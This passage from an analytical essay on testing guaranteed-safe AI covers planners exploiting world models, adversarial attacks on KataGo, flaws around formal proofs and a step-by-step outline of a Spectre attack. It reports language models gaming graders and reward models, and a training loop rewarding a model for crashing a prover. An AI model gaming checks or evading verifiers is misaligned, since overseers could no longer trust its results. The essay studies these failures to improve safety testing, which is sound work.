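On Wall, for example, correcting the stored positions removed nearly all the exploits. The removed exploits belonged to one class, and only the few that remained could belong to another.

Testers need far fewer tests to fix every flaw if each repair stops a whole class of attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and a tester draws one at random each time. If each repair stops only the attack drawn, finding the next unrepaired attack takes on average 1,000/k draws when k are left, which adds up to about 7,500 draws to repair everything. If the attacks fall into ten equal classes and each repair stops a whole class, the total is about 29 draws.

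Real repairs are often narrow. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), defenders changed a program's source code in 117 rounds, and the AI attackers still won 115 of them. The rounds were part of continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials. In one round, a check confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker read the repair and found a way around it. Without the written causes, the test would count a small variation on an old exploit as a new class whenever the repair was too narrow.

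### Where the cause can lie

Flaw classes fall into three groups, depending on where the cause lies. A robot that tidies a house could run into all of them:

- Prediction flaws are wrong predictions about variables that the model includes. The model tracks a vase but overestimates the robot's grip, so it rates a fast turn as safe.
- Omission flaws work through variables that the model leaves out. The model tracks where objects are but not how hot they get, so it approves leaving a blanket on a heater.
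- Checking flaws lie in the specification or in the tools that check plans against it. The specification forbids the robot to hit anyone, so a plan that topples a bookcase onto someone passes.

A testbed whose simulator contains only the variables in the world model cannot show an omission flaw, no matter which planner is used. The simulator and the model take the same variables and return new values for them, so any difference between their results is an error in the value of a listed variable, which is a prediction flaw. A bug in the simulator's physics does not count as an omission flaw either, because a plan that uses the bug succeeds in the testbed. A thousand experiments in such a testbed with no omission flaws would therefore not be evidence of how common these flaws are elsewhere.

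If experimenters deliberately leave a variable such as friction out of the model, they can at least measure how soon different planners run into the omission.

A planner that has access only to the model cannot search for effects the model omits, because those effects never change the score. It can still cause one by accident, and a stronger search may make such accidents more likely by pushing the modelled variables to extremes. If running a motor at full power for an hour gives the best score, the planner will choose that, and the motor may overheat even though the model has no variable for temperature.

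A planner with knowledge from outside the world model can do more than find flaws by accident. A language model that has read about electronics might know how to overheat a component that the world model treats as indestructible. The planners in the published testbed experiments had no such knowledge, so a trend measured with them covers at most the flaws that planners find by accident.

### Estimating what a search has missed

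A tester can estimate how often a search will run into unseen classes without knowing what they are. Suppose a planner has produced 200 recorded exploits, and 6 of them belong to classes that appear only once in the record. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next find belongs to an unseen class is

(classes seen once) / (exploits recorded) = 6/200 = 3%.

Of the 200 recorded exploits, 194 share a class with at least one other exploit and 6 do not. Each of those 6 would have revealed a new class if it had been found last, so the next exploit should reveal a new class about 3% of the time.

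*STADS* (2018) applied this estimate, which ecologists use for undiscovered species, to software testing. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that even when a tester has found no errors, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test input exposes one.

The 3% is a share of finds, not a count of classes. About 30 of the next 1,000 exploits found should belong to classes missing from the record, but those 30 exploits could belong to 30 different classes or all to one. The estimate is based on only six finds, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. It also doesn't measure harm, so the missing 3% could include the worst exploits.

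Above all, the estimate assumes that the same planner makes the next find. An exploit might need ten particular actions in a row, with ten choices at each step. A planner that guesses at random tries the right sequence once in ten billion attempts, so its 200 finds would almost certainly look the same whether or not the exploit exists. A planner that can work out the sequence might use it every time. This stronger planner's rate of unseen classes could be near 0% or near 100%, and better statistics would not help, because the random planner's record is the same in both cases.

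Experiments on software show how much the searcher matters. Anthropic tested its models on 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow, often without crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them by reviewing the source code, but none when it helped a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs. A Good-Turing estimate from the fuzzer's record would not have predicted what the code review could find.

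Stronger models also found more bugs with the same method. In code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory explains part of the increase, since the newer models recalled most of the bugs disclosed through 2024. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, the three models found 0, 1 and 5. The bugs were all of one broad kind, so the result shows that stronger models find harder bugs, but not that they find new kinds.

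Comparing the flaws found by two searchers can help estimate how many both missed. The security company Forescout ran an AI system on software that connects devices to networks. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) reports that the system found 33 of 82 known flaws and 66 unknown ones. If it found the same share of all flaws as of the known ones, about 40%, its 99 finds imply a total of about 246. The known flaws and the system's new finds add up to 148, so about 98 would remain undiscovered.

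This figure is rough. The system used 32 scanning rules drawn from earlier investigations, so it probably favoured flaws like the known ones, which biases the estimate downward. Three of the ten software packages were not part of the earlier investigation, which biases it upward. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither search could find.

### A changed opponent in Go

In the board game Go, a change of search exposed a weakness that a large amount of ordinary play had not. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. It had learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. Its neural network estimates who is winning and which moves are promising, and a search uses these estimates to choose a move. An opponent can exploit errors in the estimates much as a planner exploits errors in a world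 model. The board shows every variable that matters, so these errors are prediction flaws.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. While searching for a move, the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The adversary trained against KataGo first learned to exploit passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. Trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, the adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result.

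When the researchers repeated the attack, the new adversary exploited a quite different weakness. It got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo misjudged as safe, and then captured the group. This "cyclic" attack won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The weakness counts as a new class under the test above because it survived the repair and has a different cause.

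The adversary was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo because its training rewarded doing so specifically. In self-play, both sides share the same blind spot, so neither learns to exploit it. A trend relating playing strength to the weaknesses found would not have predicted this attack.

KataGo's developer and other researchers then tried to defend the program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against the defended versions:

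| Defence | Successful attack | Adversary's win rate | Positions the defended program examined per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions (December 2023 version) | Gift | 91% | 512 |
| The same version | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| Further training, including positions from both attacks (May 2024 version) | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Cyclic, with a long ring | 81% | 512 |
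| A different type of neural network | Cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

The gift attack is the only new class in the table. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. Tseng and colleagues started this adversary from an early stage of training to encourage it to explore. Another adversary, started from the same stage and trained against the version with nine rounds of retraining, still arrived at a cyclic attack.

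In this record, variations on a known kind of flaw were more common than new kinds. The variations were enough to beat every defence, because the retrained programs learned to resist particular rings rather than rings in general. A human player can learn to defend against all such rings from a short explanation.

Searching more positions per move helped the defended program against some attacks. One adversary won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but 4% when it searched 4,096. The last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% when the program searched 65,536. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Go's rules at least limit the attacks such a collection has to cover.

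### Flaws around a proof

KataGo is only a partial guide to guaranteed-safe AI because it came with no proof of its strength. The closest precedent is formally verified software, where developers have proved that a program meets a specification and other people have later looked for faults.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each is meant to keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Through code review and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs:

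| Where the flaw lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate | 0 | – |
| The connecting code between the proved part and the operating system or network | 11 | A duplicated message overwrites newer data with an old value |
| The specification | 2 | The specification lets a server carry out the same request twice |
| The verification tools | 3 | A build tool accepts every program after the prover crashes |

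The proofs rely on assumptions about the connecting code, and some of these assumptions were wrong predictions. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers used connections that can lose or duplicate messages. Three of the 11 bugs involved resource limits, and one of these is a clear omission flaw. When one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of memory during a calculation and crashed. The calculation was in verified code, but the proof did not cover memory use.

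The other five bugs are checking flaws. To demonstrate the fault in IronFleet's specification, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests, and it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not require this filtering. A planner could exploit such a gap whether or not it counts as a bug.

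The build-tool bug is more worrying for a system that trains against a verifier. The tool stopped reading after the message that verification had finished without errors, so it missed the next one, which reported that the prover had crashed. After such a crash, it would approve even a program that asserted a falsehood. An honest developer would trigger this only rarely and by accident. But a training loop that rewards an AI model for passing the check would also reward it for crashing the prover, and a strong planner might learn to do that reliably.

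The study also has encouraging results for proponents. The researchers spent more than eight months on it and looked specifically for protocol bugs, but found none. In a one-year sample of 555 bugs from four similar systems without proofs, 12 were in the protocols. Those systems are much larger and do more, so the totals are not comparable, but the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. The 16 bugs the researchers did find clustered in components that typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and their testing tools could detect 13 of them.

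However, Fonseca and colleagues excluded bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, so the clustering partly reflects where they looked.

One of the best-known flaws of the following year was in hardware. In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) describe what they call a new class of attack on processors. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions will come next and executes them early, then discards the results if the guess is wrong. Designers had assumed that these discarded calculations did not affect security.

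One version of the attack works as follows:

1. A program checks that a requested position lies inside a list before reading it. The attacker makes many valid requests, so the processor learns to expect that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker then requests a position outside the list, where a secret value is stored. The processor guesses that the check will succeed and reads the secret early.
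3. The program uses the value it has read to choose a second memory location. The processor loads that location into its cache, a small, fast memory.
4. The processor notices the wrong guess and discards the results, but the cache keeps the loaded data.
5. The attacker times reads from the possible locations. The fastest one reveals the secret value.

Spectre leaks data through the cache and the time that reads take. Every instruction still has its specified effect on the program's official state, so a proof about that state remains valid. If the proof leaves out the cache and read times, Spectre is an omission flaw. Kocher and colleagues point out that Spectre violates assumptions behind many protections, including automatic code analysis and the operating system's separation of programs.

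The operating-system kernel seL4, the core program that keeps other programs apart, has a proof that secrets do not leak between them. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that this result holds only for channels visible in the hardware model, which does not include timing. seL4's developers knew that timing could leak information when they left it out. Spectre added a powerful new way to exploit timing, so listing an omission is not enough to make it harmless.

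Closing the gap has taken years. Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the effort to prove seL4 free of such timing leaks depends entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. The processor must let the kernel either divide a component such as the cache between programs or reset it before another program runs. The kernel must also be able to wait until a fixed time before switching, so that programs can't learn anything from how long the reset took. The x86 and Arm processors tested lacked some of these functions, but an experimental processor now has them.

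This defence removes a whole class of flaws without requiring a detailed model of every cache. It covers attacks nobody has invented yet, provided they work through the components the kernel divides or resets. The same idea could help with world models. Where developers cannot model a variable accurately, they may be able to build the system so that the variable has no effect, but they first have to know that it exists.

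### What AI systems have found so far

Human researchers discovered Spectre, a new class of processor flaw. AI systems now search for software flaws on a large scale, so their results might show whether stronger search finds new classes of flaw.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks using autonomous AI tools. The NCSC stressed that the attackers were not exploiting new vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Their tools often tried weak or easily guessed passwords on systems that anyone could reach over the internet. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that the tools were common and that the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. This matches an earlier NCSC forecast,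 quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, that AI would mainly improve existing techniques until 2027.

The NCSC's statement is good evidence about what attackers have needed so far. Someone who can get in by guessing a password has no reason to look for a new flaw class, and many of these attackers used cheap open models, not the strongest ones. The statement is weaker evidence about what a strong planner would find if the familiar ways in were closed, for example by a verifier that blocked all known exploits.

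Deliberate searches by security companies are more informative. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) covers NOVA, an AI system from Palo Alto Networks that found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects. Only 8% were in categories that fuzzers have handled for years. Most of the others, such as missing permission checks, leave the program running normally.

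Extrapolating from the fuzzers' record would have given a very poor prediction of this mix, but security specialists already had names for the categories in the report. The method may partly explain this, since analysts who sort thousands of findings into an existing list may file a new class under the nearest old name. Outsiders cannot check because Palo Alto Networks has not named the affected projects.

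Some tools also start from known categories of flaw. The agents in a system built by Mandiant, Google's security company, look for permission problems and particular kinds of dangerous data flow, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026). Forescout's system used its 32 rules and was weaker at finding flaws in logic or design. Searches like these are unlikely to find many new classes of flaw, however capable the underlying model is.

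The mix of flaws found also varies by source. Elektroniktidningen's *Statistik* discusses 361 vulnerabilities that a project at Berkeley attributes to AI. Memory errors are common among them, and classic web vulnerabilities are rarer than usual. NOVA found nearly the opposite, with memory and calculation errors making up only 4% of its total. The choice of software and the search method may therefore affect the mix as much as the use of AI does. The Berkeley figures are preliminary and probably miss many flaws that AI found.

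Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file transfer tool curl, argues in Republic World's *AI-Discovered Bugs May Soon Trigger Fresh Disruptions, Cyber Experts Say* that the vulnerabilities AI models find tend to be exotic and hard to exploit. An exotic bug can still belong to a familiar class.

The findings most relevant to guaranteed-safe AI come from the second part of Anthropic's tests, which looked for undisclosed bugs. The researchers found a bug in the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them. They also found a flaw that could let the Caliptra security chip run unverified firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Components meant to stop unsafe code have had flaws before, but an AI model can now find them.

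None of these reports documents a class of flaw that specialists had not already named. An inability to discover new things does not convincingly explain this, because in November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts now understand it.

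Finding a proof differs from finding an omission flaw because a mathematical problem defines all its terms and a checker can confirm success. So the result is most relevant to prediction flaws and checking flaws, where a planner can also search within a formal description. To find an omission flaw on purpose, a planner needs facts missing from the description, which it could get from its training data or from experiments.

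### Whether a model must list every undiscovered flaw

In an online forum debate about Dalrymple's plan, a critic illustrated a small version of this problem with a very modest guarantee, that a screen always shows which program a computer is running. An AI system could defeat this guarantee with a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. The critic asked whether the formal world model would have to contain every zero-day, or whether developers would have to verify all of the computer's hardware and software. Another participant believed the plan did require verifying everything on the computer, and doubted that this was feasible.

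A supporter replied that the model only has to detect when it cannot rule out a flaw, without identifying the flaw itself. The system would then reject the action. Training would penalize such actions, so the AI would learn to propose simpler ones that are easier to verify.

The critic accepted that this makes the task easier. To show that a computer in a given state has no dangerous flaw, a verifier must bound the worst harm that every possible action could cause, but to approve one action, it needs a bound only for that action. For example, opening a text file of a fixed size uses a small part of the software, which a verifier might be able to check even if there are serious flaws elsewhere.

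The critic still did not foresee a method that could prove such bounds for actions useful enough to compete with ordinary software. Proving them for actions that affect people seemed even harder, because it is unclear how anyone would prove that a sentence will not persuade its readers in a way they would have objected to beforehand.

The supporter's answer works best when the unknown flaw lies in software that the model represents. The verifier can then detect that a component has no proof and reject actions that use it. With an omission flaw, no proof may appear to be missing, so the verifier may approve an unsafe action. Before Spectre was known, a verifier whose model left out caches and timing could have proved that a program never read another program's memory, and approved it. Allowing only a short list of fixed operations would have offered more protection, because Spectre depends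 on running carefully chosen sequences of instructions. That restriction would also have ruled out most of the useful programs an AI system could write.

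## What a testbed trend can show critics and proponents

Critics and proponents of guaranteed-safe AI could agree on every measurement from a testbed experiment and still reach opposite conclusions. They might extend different curves beyond the data or disagree about what caused the trend.

### Two curves through the same points

Suppose a planner chooses among 100, 1,000 or 10,000 random plans, and an experimenter measures how much the world model overrates its choice. Measured in typical errors, the results are about 3.0, 3.7 and 4.3. Two formulas fit them well:

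| Plans compared | √(2 ln N) | 2.15 × N^0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.03 | 3.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.61 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| 1 million | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| 1 trillion | 7.4 | 17.1 |

The first formula is the bound for Gaussian errors. The second is what a power-law tail with an index of about 13 would produce, a far lighter tail than the one with an index of 2 in the earlier examples. The two formulas differ by at most about 3% between 100 and 10,000 plans, but more than twofold at a trillion. A proponent could extend the first curve and a critic could extend the second, and the data would support both.

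More precise measurements would help only a little, because the experimenter would have to measure to within about 1% to distinguish the curves at 1,000 plans. Searching a million plans would help more, since the curves are 15% apart there.

Theory can give a reason to favour one curve, but that reason depends on the theory's assumptions. Jia and colleagues prove that the chosen plan is on average at most 2σ√(2 ln N) worse than the best candidate, where σ is the scale of the prediction errors and N is the number of candidates. The proof assumes that the errors are light-tailed and independent of the plans' true costs, and that the candidates are fixed in advance. The cross-entropy method adapts its candidates during the search, so Jia and colleagues treat the formula as a prediction to test.

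The choice of curve also matters in forecasts about language models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely the most dangerous of many queries was to get harmful instructions out of a model. They fitted a curve to the ten riskiest queries in a small sample and extended it to a much larger one. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a rival method that fitted a standard distribution to the whole sample.

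An experimenter with a testbed could forecast a world model's largest errors in the same way, but only for plans from the same source as the test plans.

### Smooth curves for reward models

The best-known successful extrapolation in this area concerns reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then used a small reward model to select a language model's answers and scored those answers with the large model, treating its score as the true one. As selection got stronger, the true score rose and then fell.

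They measured the strength of selection by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's ordinary ones. For picking the best of n answers, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the true score followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it predicted the results well. This was a real advance prediction, but the step was smaller than it sounds. A sixtyfold increase in answers raised d only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

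The formula didn't hold for another search method. When Gao and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead, the true score followed d(α − β log d). When they plotted the true score against the small reward model's score rather than against d, the two methods looked much more alike. This supports measuring planner strength by the model's own score.

Gao and colleagues briefly compared language models of two sizes and found that the one with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model about as much as the one with 1.2 billion. Critics might instead expect larger language models to exploit a reward model more.

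Later work has extended these results without settling which curve is right:

- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers training methods that have no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the shape found for picking the best of n, fitted about equally well.
- *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the true score changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. If those conditions hold, an experimenter who has seen the score peak knows that it will not recover. One who has seen only the rise doesn't know whether a peak is coming.
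- Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the best achievable true score grows with M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

Aouad and colleagues also found that two curves fit their results almost equally well. For their smallest reward model, they varied M from 600 to 300,000. A curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, and one based on log M explained 99.0%. If both curves pass through the ends of the measured range, a further millionfold increase in data would bring the total gain to 2.6 times the measured gain under √(log M) and 3.2 times under log M. The evidence for √(log M) was clearer for larger reward models trained on noise-free comparisons.

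### Sudden changes with capability

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found cases in which extrapolation fails. They trained agents in four simulated settings (traffic, a COVID response, blood glucose control and an Atari game) with nine deliberately flawed rewards, and made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents got a lower true reward, and in four of those five the drop came with a sudden change in behaviour.

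In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway kept their speed but the stopped car never arrived. This was hard to predict from the smaller networks' behaviour, and Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends is not enough to catch every case.

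Later studies of language models that write code had mixed results. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar threshold, with models visibly exploiting an automatic grader only once they were large enough to show signs of understanding how to fool it. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend when it compared programs' scores on tests the models could see with their scores on hidden tests. More capable models had a smaller gap between the two, though it never reached zero.

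Both trends can hold because the flaws differ. In the traffic simulation, stopping the car earned more reward than any plan that did the task as intended. In SpecBench, a program that does everything the specification requires also passes the visible tests, so a capable model can get the top score without exploiting them. The same difference could determine whether a stronger planner exploits a world model. If a good plan scores nearly as high as any plan can, the planner may find it and stop exploiting the model. But the planner will tend towards plans that the model scores too high if only those can reach the highest scores.

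Even a sudden change can be predictable if experimenters already know the flaw. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predicted the training step at which at least half of a coding model's answers would exploit its grader. They fitted a simple simulation to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and applied it to a model with 4 billion. The typical prediction was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. But both models trained on the same pool of problems, with the same two known loopholes, so the method can't predict when a model will find a third loophole.

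Smooth trends are also less common than the famous examples suggest. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed attempts to predict language models' performance on particular tasks from small-scale results. Only 39% of cases closely followed a linear trend, and seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely alter the trend.

All these results concern flawed rewards or incomplete tests, not flawed world models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a world model ranks two policies the wrong way round, some flawed reward does the same in the real environment. The converse doesn't hold, because if reward depends only on which action the agent takes, a flawed reward can still reverse a ranking but an error about what the actions lead to can't. Results about rewards are therefore useful analogies for world models, but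 they don't show how fast world-model exploitation grows.

### If exploitation rises

When exploitation rises with planner strength, a critic may infer that the world model tested will be less safe with a stronger planner unless developers repair it. It is much harder to justify the same conclusion about world models in general. On Wall, correcting one defect in the data removed nearly all the exploitation, so an experimenter has to look for such a defect before fitting a trend.

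A larger search can change which plans the planner considers, as well as how many. Jia and colleagues removed this complication by having the world model choose from random subsets of a fixed list of plans whose true outcomes they knew. On PushT, the list had 900 plans per task. At least one plan worked in 73% of tasks, and the model's choice worked in 69%. On the robot-arm tasks in Metaworld, the list had 30 action sequences from demonstrations. At least one worked in 95% of tasks, but the model's choice worked in only about half, compared with 45% for a random choice. More options helped little on Metaworld because the model barely distinguished sequences that would work from those that wouldn't.

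If proponents dismiss such a result because the model is a learned network rather than an audited one, they can't consistently count a good result from a learned network in their favour.

### If exploitation levels off

A proponent can infer from a flat curve that this planner's exploitation of this model has a limit in this testbed. The limit may come from the model itself, but the curve may also be flat because the search has run out of new plans, the planner is stuck, or the exploitation rate is already close to 100%.

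An average can also hide opposite trends. Jia and colleagues sorted the Metaworld tasks by how well the model ranked their 30 action sequences. When there were more sequences to choose from, success rose from 47% to 63% in the group with the best rankings and fell from 42% to 32% in the group with the worst. Part of this contrast follows from the sorting, because having more options by definition raises success when the model ranks them well and lowers it when the model ranks them badly. Still, a system that is safe on average could be getting steadily worse on a recognizable group of tasks.

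A plateau may be temporary too. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes language models that exploited their reward early in training, solved problems honestly for a while, and then went back to exploiting the reward. One of them, Phi-4-mini, did not relapse when the problems were easier. When the researchers limited how many correct answers counted towards each training update, the relapse came sooner. Exploitation in a testbed could likewise level off because the tasks are easy. An experimenter can check this by keeping the world model the same and making good plans rarer, for instance by moving the goals further away.

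### If exploitation falls after a repair

A fall in exploitation after a repair supports the proponents' view that many exploits share a cause that people can find and remove. Wall is the clearest example, and developers could have fixed it without a perfect simulator. When Tian and colleagues corrected the training data using agent positions read from the pictures, the adversarial rate fell to 3%, about as low as with positions from the simulator.

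The fall could have other explanations:

- The planner may have got unlucky on the original problems. If experimenters choose problems because the planner failed on them, some will go better the second time by chance. Fresh problems avoid this.
- The extra training may have helped, whatever the correction, although Tian and colleagues ruled this out on Wall.
- The repaired model may simply predict failure more often. A model that rejects every plan has no exploits and no use, so experimenters should also report how many good plans it still accepts.
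- The old planner may no longer find the flaws that remain. In Go, newly trained adversaries beat every repaired program.

A repair can also damage other predictions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also used comparisons to repair a model of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The average error rose from 0.038 to 0.043 when the comparisons came from all over the puzzle, but fell to 0.026 when they were concentrated where copies of the model disagreed. A critic can therefore reasonably ask for a test with a newly trained planner across the whole testbed, including tasks that worked before the repair.

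### If no exploit appears against a verified model

This result is hypothetical, because none of the testbed experiments used a verified model. If 300 searches produced no exploit, we could say with 95% confidence that this planner exploits the model on fewer than 1% of such problems. That would be useful to a developer planning to deploy the same planner on the same kind of problem.

A testbed trend is much weaker evidence about the open world. If someone has correctly proved that the model covers everything the simulator can do, no planner of any strength can find an exploit in the testbed, whether or not the approach works outside it. The experiment does test whether the proof, the specification and the checking software contain mistakes, and these have failed before in verified software.

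A result with no exploits may also come from a model that allows almost nothing. In a simulated kitchen, Jia and colleagues tested two world models trained on recordings of real robots. With the standard planners, the robot solved 75 and 80 of 90 tasks, but a robot that stood still solved 69. A verifier that approved only standing still would therefore have a 77% success rate and no exploits. To detect this, a testbed needs tasks that a motionless robot fails.

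### One exploit against many clean tests

A soundness claim covers every plan, so a single real exploit refutes it for that model. If the model predicts that a car will stop within 40 m and the car takes 41 m, the model is not sound, however many other predictions were right. The experimenter first has to rule out a fault in the simulator or the measurement. A test that finds no exploit is evidence only about the planners tested.

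Probabilistic guarantees are harder to refute. Suppose a verifier proves that a plan fails at most once in 10,000 runs on average. One failure in 100 runs would be suspicious, but it could still happen by chance about 1% of the time if the guarantee were true.

Refuting one world model doesn't refute guaranteed-safe AI, because developers can build a better model. Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh testbed results both with and without exploits. Suppose a testbed shows no exploit with probability 0.95 if guaranteed-safe AI would hold up in the open world, and 0.8 if it would not. The second figure is high because many causes of failure, such as variables nobody thought of, are absent from a testbed. The first is below 1 because a team can build a bad model even if the approach is good.

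Someone who starts at even odds should then move as follows:

- After no exploit, the probability of success is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8), or 54%.
- After an exploit, the probability of failure is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 80%.

The same evidence leaves people with different starting points far apart:

| Probability of success before the test | After no exploit | After an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (critic) | 23% | 6% |
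| 50% | 54% | 20% |
| 80% (proponent) | 83% | 50% |

Ten independent clean tests would raise a 50% probability to about 85%. But ten testbeds with the same planner and kind of simulator are not independent, because if the first lacks the variable that would cause trouble, the others probably lack it too.

A better test would be more likely to show an exploit if the approach is going to fail. Suppose a new design lowers the probability of a clean result from 0.8 to 0.3 if the approach will fail, and from 0.95 to 0.9 if it will succeed. Starting from even odds, a clean result would then raise the probability of success to 75%, and an exploit would raise the probability of failure to 88%. Critics and proponents would therefore learn more from either result than they would with the old design.

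### A ladder with the top rung held back

Experimenters could improve the test by building a series of environments and saving the largest for last. For example, they could build rooms with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 movable objects, fit curves to the results from the first three, and use the fourth to choose between the curves. Critics and proponents would write down their predictions for the fifth before anyone runs it, so neither side could claim to have predicted a result it only explained afterwards.

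Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran such a ladder for language models in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted trends in prediction error to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them at 67 to 134 million and tested them at 268 million. The trends extrapolated well over about one order of magnitude. Further out, curves fitted to different samples of the same experiments diverged widely, although they agreed near the data. A superhuman planner may be many orders of magnitude beyond a testbed planner, so a successful ladder would justify predictions only for the next few rungs.

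Their results also depended on careful tuning. With 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, no trend was visible, while 256 combinations gave an accurate one. Small models were the most sensitive to these settings. If the same is true of planners, an experimenter who uses default settings in every environment could mistake poor tuning for a trend in exploitation. Tuning and repeating experiments also take the least compute in the small environments. For language models, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

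Researchers have so far built only parts of such a ladder for world models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues used mazes of four sizes but did not measure exploitation. Jia and colleagues wrote down predictions about the effects of a larger search. Their predictions about its drawbacks held, but they also predicted that it would solve at most three more Metaworld problems with JEPA-WM, and it solved seven more. That difference could be chance, but nobody would have noticed it without a written prediction.

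### Different searches and hidden variables

Experimenters should change the search method as well as its budget. Jia and colleagues compared several planners on the same 96 PushT problems with the same cost function:

| Planner | Predictions per plan | Solved with DINO-WM | Solved with JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy method | 9,000 | 62 | 68 |
| Four times as many candidates | 36,000 | 70 | 70 |
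| Smoother random action sequences | 9,000 | 71 | 78 |
| Search started from demonstrations | 9,000 | 80 | 79 |

With both models, changing how the planner drew its candidates helped at least as much as quadrupling their number. How a planner divides its budget also matters. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, one long search solved 70 of 144 PushT problems, while several shorter searches with the same total number of candidates solved 52. A curve drawn against the number of candidates therefore describes only one search method. Because these figures are success rates, they don't show which planner exploits the model most. A thorough test would add planners that follow the slope of the score and planners trained to defeat the model, like the adversaries in Go.

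To test for omitted variables, a second team could add a few to the simulator without telling the team that builds the world model. For example, the floor might get slippery when wet, or a motor might weaken as it heats up. The builders could collect data and audit their model as they would in a real project. The experimenters would then count how many hidden variables the builders discovered, how many the planner encountered, and how many a monitor caught before they caused harm. Some simulators should contain no hidden variables, so that builders can't succeed by suspecting one everywhere.

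None of the testbed experiments used a second team in this way. Jia and colleagues deliberately damaged their own models, so they knew where the defects were. The mistake in the Wall data is closer to the proposed test because the people who trained the model didn't know about it. However, it concerned a variable that the model included.

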